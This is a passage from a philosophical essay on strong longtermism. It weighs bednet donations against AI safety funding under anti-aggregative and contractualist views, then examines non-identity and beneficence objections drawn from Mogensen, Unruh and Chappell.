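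Bednets also spread small chances over many people, rather than offering anyone certain rescue, since nobody knows who would have died without a net. If, for illustration, $1 billion of nets protects 200 million people, each of them gains a 1 in 800 chance of escaping death. The table adds a third option, which uses the surveyed researchers' 5% risk of an AI catastrophe instead of 0.1%.

| Use of $1 billion | Chance of survival each person gains | Expected lives saved among people alive today | Chance of saving anyone |
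|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1 in 800 | 250,000 | Almost certain |
| AI safety (0.1% risk) | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI safety (5% risk) | 1 in 2,000 | 4 million | 1 in 2,000 |

Judged ex ante, bednets and AI safety work differ only in degree. A person's claim to a bednet is 125 times as strong as a claim to AI safety work if the risk from AI is 0.1%, but only two and a half times as strong if the risk is 5%. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues for funding bednets over reducing existential risk. But it concedes that bednets also spread small chances of benefit over a large group, and that AI safety work would take priority if the risk and our ability to reduce it were large enough.

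The contrast is much starker ex post. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Moreno, 2022) explains why with two cases. In one, we reduce by 0.1 percentage points the risk that a ship carrying 1,000 people will sink. In the other, we give 1,000 patients a drug that reduces each patient's separate risk of death by the same amount. Either way we save one life in expectation, but we have only a 0.1% chance of saving anyone on the ship, compared with a more than 60% chance of saving at least one patient. Distributing bednets is like giving the drug, while working on existential risk is like protecting the ship, because the catastrophe happens to everyone or to no one.

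### Lisa's choice and Sarah's choice

Heikkinen uses two cases to show that anti-aggregative views conflict with strong longtermism. In the first, Lisa has $1 million that a will reserves for medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. Heikkinen thinks a strong longtermist would set up the foundation, whereas on any anti-aggregative view Lisa should save the life.

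This case is a weak test of DSL. As Heikkinen acknowledges, the 2021 paper is mainly about money that people may spend on any cause, and a million minor ailments may not amount to very high stakes. Heikkinen offers the case as an illustration and suggests that humanity's survival may be similar to Lisa's foundation, since it would give vast numbers of people the moderate benefit of existing.

In the second case, Sarah can give $1 million to any cause. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor families, would use it to help about a thousand households. Giving it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI, would have a tiny chance of greatly improving a vast number of future lives. Heikkinen adopts the ex ante view, on which each household has a much stronger claim than any future person, and concludes that Sarah should give to GiveDirectly.

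However, Heikkinen concedes that we should not save one identified person if too many *statistical* lives (lives we can expect to save without knowing whose they are) would be lost as a result. To allow for this, Frick treats individual claims as only part of what makes an act right. Heikkinen follows him, and so stipulates that the AI donation has more expected value than the cash transfers "but not by an overwhelmingly large amount".

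That stipulation removes what the stakes-sensitivity argument asserts. If the far-future option is thousands of times better, as Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply, Sarah's case is not an example of the decisions P2 describes.

### Curran's case against future claims

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues that future people's claims are too weak to compete on either way of judging risk. She assumes that future people can have claims just as we do, and so sets aside the complication that our choices affect who will exist.

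In her main case, Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. It would save 50 lives in expectation.

Ex ante, each patient has a claim against near-certain death, and each member of the public has a claim against an extra risk of 1 in 2 million. On no aggregation, the patients clearly win. On partial aggregation, the answer depends on whether the public's claims are relevant. Curran derives a test from Voorhoeve's work, on which my claim is relevant to yours only if I would be allowed to protect myself instead of helping you. If Harry sees a child choking across a road, he must cross to help, even if there is a very small risk that a car will kill him. Curran concludes that tiny risks of death are irrelevant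 to near-certain death.

The test is less favourable to bednets because the people who would receive them do not face near-certain death. I would surely be allowed to refuse a 1 in 2,000 risk of dying even if accepting it would spare a stranger a 1 in 800 risk. So if the risk from AI is 5%, the claims of people alive today pass Curran's test and are numerous enough to outweigh the claims to bednets. If the risk is 0.1%, their claims pass only if I may refuse a risk of just 1 in 100,000, which is harder to defend.

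Her ex post argument is a stronger objection. Either nobody dies or 100 million people do, so the public has 100 million claims, each discounted by 99.99995%. Since there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die, Arthur can't claim that his research saves 50 unidentified people, who outnumber the ten patients. Nor can he tell the ten that he let them die to save others, because he is almost certain that he will save nobody.

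One reply is to first decide which claims are relevant by looking at the harm people would suffer, and only then discount for probability. One person's death is relevant to another's, so the public's claims would then add up. Curran objects with the case of a flight path that would save many travellers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on an island's only inhabitant. Inconvenience is irrelevant to death, so on this method we could never allow the flights.

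Francis nevertheless defends the relevance of small risks. He imagines that we can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a 1 in 10,000 risk that eight million New Yorkers will die. He argues that we should protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives in expectation, because a small risk of death is still relevant when weighed against certain death.

Curran considers a similar problem in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter on contractualism. This is Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it is permitted by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. A government can either remove the danger or pay to treat Donald, a dying patient in a faraway city. Curran says that governments seem to have a duty to deal with such risks, but her argument appears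 to favour treating Donald.

She replies that we can justify a whole *programme* of disaster prevention, since over many projects a government can expect to save lives. She thinks that this justification doesn't extend to work on catastrophic risk, where the chances are too small. Greaves and MacAskill's lower figure supports her, because even a programme that removed the whole 0.1% risk from AI would probably save nobody. But she admits that the reply has limits. On a strict no-aggregation view, for example, it would not justify a programme with only a 70% chance of saving lives.

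### Does the objection prove too much?

Greaves and MacAskill reply that anti-aggregative views would excuse us from duties we plainly have. They mention a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, and people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce their carbon footprint. In each case, the expected benefit to any other individual is tiny. They think the person must act in at least some of these cases, and that the most natural explanation is that the stakes are high.

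They also admit that none of these people passes up a chance to save many identified lives, which makes the examples unlike a choice between present and future people. Heikkinen's answer relies on the same difference. On partial aggregation, small benefits matter until they compete with something much weightier. I may have to give up an hour to vote, but not if that means leaving someone to die. Heikkinen adds that full aggregationists also struggle to explain why we must vote when one vote seems to make no difference, and that non-consequentialists can appeal to other grounds, such as civic duty.

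This answer seems right. The examples show that tiny chances of benefit can outweigh a person's convenience, but a donor choosing between AI safety and bednets is weighing those chances against other people's lives.

### Is aggregation the crux?

Mogensen thinks Transmitter Room refutes the Stakes Principle, but he doesn't think aggregation is the main obstacle to a duty to the far future. He imagines a choice between saving one patient and vaccinating a whole population. If identified lives always came first, we would have to save the patient even if the vaccine would save millions. He considers this too implausible to take seriously.

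His example refutes a purely ex ante view, which is why Frick and Heikkinen both move away from one. But it does not affect Curran's ex post argument, because the vaccine is almost certain to save millions of people, whose claims are as strong as the patient's.

The volcano is a better test because there, too, the government will probably save nobody. The example may appeal to us partly because a government has a duty to its own citizens, but removing the danger still seems right if Donald lives in the same city. The chance of saving the city is 0.05%, the same as the chance that $1 billion of AI safety work would prevent a catastrophe if the risk is 5%. If we count that chance in full for the city, it would be odd to dismiss it for the whole world.

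Mogensen's position is therefore the stronger one, although the volcano case supports it better than his own example does. P1 needs to be restricted to high stakes that consist of serious benefits or harms to people, or chances of them, because a vast total of trivial pleasures creates no duty to abandon Jones. Anyone who rejects the restricted premise because the chances are small will find it hard to justify ordinary disaster planning. The objection still has some force if $1 billion buys only a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving anyone, but in that case it is close to the worry about fanaticism, which is also a problem for full aggregationists.

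## Does a better future create a duty to bring it about?

P1 could fail even with that restriction. Two critics accept that an option may have far better results but deny that we must therefore choose it. Mogensen doubts that there is such a duty when our choice determines who will exist in the future. Charlotte Unruh argues that we have no general duty to do as much good as possible.

### Why our choices change who will exist

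Every person grows from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. So anything that affects when people meet, move house or have sex also affects who is born, and the differences multiply as those children have children. If a country rebuilds its energy system, then a few centuries later its population will probably include none of the people who would have lived there otherwise.

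Suppose the new system makes life in the year 2400 much better. It doesn't make the people alive then better off, because without it they would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Philosophers usually discuss it as a puzzle about harm, but Unruh (2019) points out in *Can we benefit in non-identity cases?* that it also applies to benefits. Thornley explains, in a summary of Mogensen's paper, that even an extraordinary life isn't better for someone than never existing, because people who never exist have no well-being to compare it with.

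This need not threaten ASL. Mogensen accepts that if two possible populations are the same size, the one with the higher average well-being is better, whoever is in it, but he doubts that we have a duty to choose it.

### Hiroko's choice

Mogensen tests the idea with a case called Conception or Delay. Hiroko plans to have a child but has an infection that will clear within a year. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, but if she waits, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go less well, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition.

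Many people think Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better but argues that it may be optional. He first changes the case so that waiting would mean having no child. It seems Hiroko may then have the blind child. Next he supposes that the child she could have now would be sighted, and waiting would still mean having none. It seems she may then choose to have none. But if she may have a blind child rather than none, and no child rather than a sighted one, why would it be wrong for her to have a blind child rather than a sighted one?

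Mogensen says this isn't a proof, because permissions do not always combine in this way. But he thinks anyone who says that Hiroko must wait has to explain why, and he rejects the explanations he considers. The sacrifice of remaining childless can't make the difference, because we can suppose that Hiroko would be just as happy without children. The fact that waiting has the better outcome can't explain it either, because having a happy child rather than none plausibly has the better outcome too, and nobody has to do that.

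Elizabeth Harman offers another explanation. On her view, Hiroko harms her child by conceiving now, and could provide similar benefits without the harm by waiting. Mogensen replies with the case of a doctor who can save only one of two patients and may save either, even though one would have a painful recovery and the other a painless one. The comparison seems weak because both patients exist and have a claim to be saved, while no unconceived child has a claim to be chosen. The patients' claims are a good reason not to choose between them based on how painful their recovery would be.

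A more promising explanation is that Hiroko has authority over her own body. Even if she would lose nothing by having a child, she may decline to become pregnant for the same reason that I may keep my kidney. This explains why she is permitted to have no child, but it does much less to explain why she is permitted to have the blind child rather than the sighted one, since she goes through a pregnancy either way.

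Authority over one's body also has no bearing on most decisions about the far future. Suppose an official must choose between two equally cheap water systems for a new city. Under the first, the people who live there in 300 years will live to 90. Under the second, different people will live there and die at 40, though their lives will still be worth living. An official who picks the second system on a whim seems to act wrongly, not just to miss a chance to do something admirable.

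Mogensen could reply that dying at 40 falls below what we think of as normal. Our intuitions seem to depend on a threshold of this kind. Many people say that Hiroko must wait to avoid having a blind child, but not that she must wait to have a child with exceptionally keen senses. Mogensen expects future people to be richer and healthier than we are, so most improvements to their lives would be more like giving a child keen senses than preventing blindness. If the official were choosing between lifespans of 90 and 130 years, a duty would be less obvious. But Mogensen doubts that any standard of normality matters so much, and he leaves open which of the two intuitions we should give up.

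### From one child to the whole future

Much less is at stake in Hiroko's choice than in the future of humanity, so a defender of P1 can accept that she need not wait. Mogensen responds by imagining that she faces the same choice repeatedly. If she may refuse to wait once, she may presumably refuse every time, and she may resolve in advance to do so. Each refusal makes the outcome worse by about the same amount, so with enough repetitions the total loss is as large as we like, and she still has no duty to prevent it.

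The weak point is the inference from being permitted to refuse each appeal to being permitted to refuse them all. I may walk past a charity collector today, but it would be wrong to resolve never to help anyone. One explanation is that each appeal gives me a reason too slight to create a duty by itself, but these reasons add up. Mogensen allows that some moral reasons, such as reasons to do small favours, may be slight in this way.

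The repetition argument works if the reason to wait has no power at all to create a duty, because zero power multiplied by a thousand is still zero. But a defender of P1 denies that the reason lacks this power, so Mogensen needs an independent account of how a moral reason could lack it.

### Reasons that permit but do not require

Mogensen finds such an account in the work of Joshua Gert, who distinguishes two strengths a reason can have. Its justifying strength is its power to make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and its requiring strength is its power to make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

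Suppose I have promised to meet a friend for lunch. I may break the promise to try to save a stranger's life at great risk to myself. I may also spend the afternoon playing video games rather than take that risk. But I may not play video games rather than keep my promise. The reason to attempt the rescue has enough justifying strength to make breaking the promise permissible, but too little requiring strength to oblige me to give up the games. The promise does have enough requiring strength to oblige me to give them up.

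The example shows that the two strengths can differ, but they differ there because the rescue is dangerous. If it were safe, I would have to attempt it. Mogensen needs a reason that has no requiring strength even when acting on it requires no sacrifice, and he suggests self-interest. My own interests can justify me in not helping someone else, but I do nothing morally wrong if I neglect them when nothing else worthwhile is at stake. My interests may be special, though, because I am entitled to waive them but not anyone else's.

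According to what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the fact that an act would create someone with a good life is a reason of this purely justifying kind. It justifies the act in proportion to how good the life would be, but never requires it. If the view is right, Hiroko has more reason to wait but no duty to. The view also explains why a couple need not have a child they know would be happy, but may have one even if this burdens other people.

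It seems wrong to have a child whose life would be full of suffering, so Mogensen's asymmetric version, the Non-Requiring View+, gives the badness of such lives requiring strength. The goodness of happy lives can still justify accepting some bad ones. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain why it is permissible for humanity to continue, since some people in every generation will have diseases that make their lives not worth living.

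To block the argument, the requiring strength of good lives has to be zero, or at least not add up across people. Suppose each future life had a thousandth of the requiring strength of a present one. On the smallest estimate of the future's size, $100 of AI safety work saves 100 future lives in expectation. Those would count as a tenth of a present life, which is still four times what $100 spent on bednets achieves.

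### Which duties to the future would remain?

On the asymmetric view, we have no duty to turn good future lives into excellent ones. We also have no duty to prevent extinction for the sake of happy people who would otherwise never live, although the people the catastrophe would kill still have claims on us. We do have a duty to prevent a future full of miserable lives, at least if this doesn't mean losing a much larger number of good ones.

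On this view, we would have to prevent a permanent tyranny that would keep its subjects in constant torment. But suppose their lives would instead be dreary and fearful but just worth living, and that without the tyranny a different population of the same size would flourish. Preventing the tyranny would be enormously better, yet we would have no duty to either population to prevent it, even if doing so required no sacrifice. That is hard to believe, and it weakens the part of Greaves and MacAskill's case that otherwise holds on most views in population ethics.

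If the justifying strength of good lives adds up, the view also implies that a vast future could make it permissible for a donor to break promises or neglect duties to people alive now, except where those duties are absolute. So the view does not give priority to the present. Shivani is permitted to give to bednets or to AI safety, and Mogensen thinks that working for the far future may serve the highest good.

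Chappell gives a reason to doubt the asymmetry. We can avoid creating a miserable person for that person's sake, even though the person then never exists. He sees no barrier to creating happy people for their sakes in the same way. That seems right, and it shows that we have a reason to create happy people, which Mogensen accepts. But it doesn't show that this reason can make it wrong not to create them.

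### Would the objection excuse us from climate action?

Greaves and MacAskill reply that cutting carbon emissions also changes who will exist, yet we clearly ought to do it. If non-identity removed our duties to the far future, it would also remove our duty to cut emissions.

The reply shows that we would be wrong to conclude that we have no duties concerning future people. But it supports P1 only if the duty to cut emissions comes from the value of better future lives. The duty could have another source, such as the harm climate change does to people who are already alive, whose existence no longer depends on what we do.

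A duty to future people might also follow from Unruh's other work. On her hybrid account of harm, as summarised on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, people suffer harm if their well-being is negative or if they are worse off than before. Someone who loses her home to a flood in 2300 is worse off than she was the day before, even if she would never have existed without the emissions that caused the flood. So we could have a duty not to cause the flood. Unruh also argues that the present generation is responsible for future people because it brings them into existence, much as parents are responsible for their children.

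A 2020 New Statesman article describes Samuel Scheffler's suggestion that some of our strongest reasons to prevent a distant disaster may come instead from the interests and concerns of people alive now. Most of us would despair if humanity were about to end, which shows how much we already care that others will come after us. That concern gives us a good reason to prevent extinction, but the reason does not grow in proportion to the number of future lives, because few people would despair ten billion times as much at losing 10²⁴ future lives as at losing 10¹⁴.

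If the warming were natural and we could stop it with little sacrifice, we would probably still have a duty to stop it. The duty therefore can't rest only on the wrong of causing harm, but it could rest on the importance of sparing people floods and famines, as opposed to making good lives better. So the climate reply is more persuasive for disasters that future people would live through, such as a cruel tyranny, than for extinction, which leaves no later people to suffer.

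### Is beneficence limited from the start?

Unruh's objection to P1 concerns beneficence, the duty to help others, and does not depend on who will exist. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we must do as much good as possible whenever this breaches none of our other duties. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011) notes that this may be too demanding, and that other deontologists can say that at some point we have done all we are obliged to do.

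P1 allows for such a limit through prerogatives. On this view, we have a general duty to do good, but a large enough sacrifice can excuse us from it. In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best* (2025), Unruh argues that deontologists can reject this view. She maintains in the abstract on PhilPeople that exempting cases involving constraints or prerogatives is not enough to reconcile deontology with a duty to make the far future go best.

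She defends the view that beneficence is an *imperfect* duty, which means that we must help others often enough but have latitude about whom to help and how. She draws on David Wiggins, who thinks that most duties to help arise from particular facts, such as our history, our relation to the person in need, or a cause we have committed ourselves to, like music or education. On her view, we don't need an excuse for doing less than the best, because we have no duty to do the best.

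The two views differ most when doing more good requires no extra sacrifice. If prerogatives are excuses based on sacrifice, Shivani has no excuse for choosing bednets when AI safety would do thousands of times more good for the same money. On Unruh's view, she may choose bednets without an excuse, as long as she helps others often enough.

Chappell finds this much latitude indefensible. Suppose someone is drowning, and my finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. I lift my finger without pressing, and explain that the rescue would not have advanced music. I have plainly behaved terribly. Chappell then adds a second button that would support the arts, and only whichever button I press first will work. Some people may think I can now choose the arts. But if the first button would instead prevent a genocide, I must press it. So even if our commitments give us some latitude,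 it shrinks as the stakes rise.

Unruh could accept the verdict on the drowning person by treating rescue as a strict duty, separate from the general duty to help. The genocide case is harder for her, because the number of people saved seems to make the difference. But everyone the button saves already exists and would otherwise die. Suppose the button instead ensured that the people of some distant century had excellent lives, in place of different people whose lives would have been good. It is much less clear that I must then give up the arts, however many people live in that century. Chappell's cases are strong evidence against unlimited latitude in helping people who exist, but they don't answer Mogensen.

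### Two meanings of "ought"

Chappell also thinks that philosophers focus too much on duty. "You ought to do it" can mean that you would act wrongly if you didn't, but it can also mean that you have most reason to do it. A good person wants to know what is most worth doing, as well as how to avoid wrongdoing. Chappell considers P1 indisputable when "ought" has the second meaning.

That goes too far, because a good person would still free Jones from the transmitter room, however many viewers missed the match. But the weaker reading avoids much of the trouble in this section. Mogensen agrees that Hiroko has more moral reason to wait, and allows that we might even say she *ought* to wait without being obliged to. In an example he borrows from John Broome, you ought to try a mangosteen if you never have, but it would be an exaggeration to say that you have an obligation to.

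On this reading, DSL is easier to defend and still important. Many people assume that they have more reason to help those alive today, and DSL implies that they are mistaken in the most important decisions. But it no longer implies that anyone who neglects the far future acts wrongly. We could not blame a donor for choosing bednets, and it would be harder to justify taxing people for the sake of distant generations. MacAskill and colleagues want the stronger claim, since they say what we are "morally required" to do. P1's mention of prerogatives also fits the stronger claim better, because we need prerogatives only where we would otherwise have a duty.

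Unruh anticipates the weaker reading and argues that if duty requires no sacrifices for either people today or later generations, it is hard to see why the size of the future should matter. Someone who sets resources aside for later generations has picked one of several acceptable ways to fulfil an imperfect duty. Chappell answers that a good person is not content with fulfilling that duty and will care which option does more good. His answer is convincing about what to admire or aim for, but it gives up the claim that Unruh set out to refute.

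There is also a position between the two readings. In an example by the philosopher Joe Horton, two children are in a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but either way your arms will be crushed. It is permissible to stay out, but wrong to go in and save only one child. Similarly, Shivani might have no duty to give her money away, but a duty to choose the better cause if she does give. Unruh would presumably reply that the choice of cause is still up to Shivani. Also, both of Horton's children are already alive and need rescuing, so the comparison supports a duty to the far future only if the prospect of good future lives has some requiring strength.
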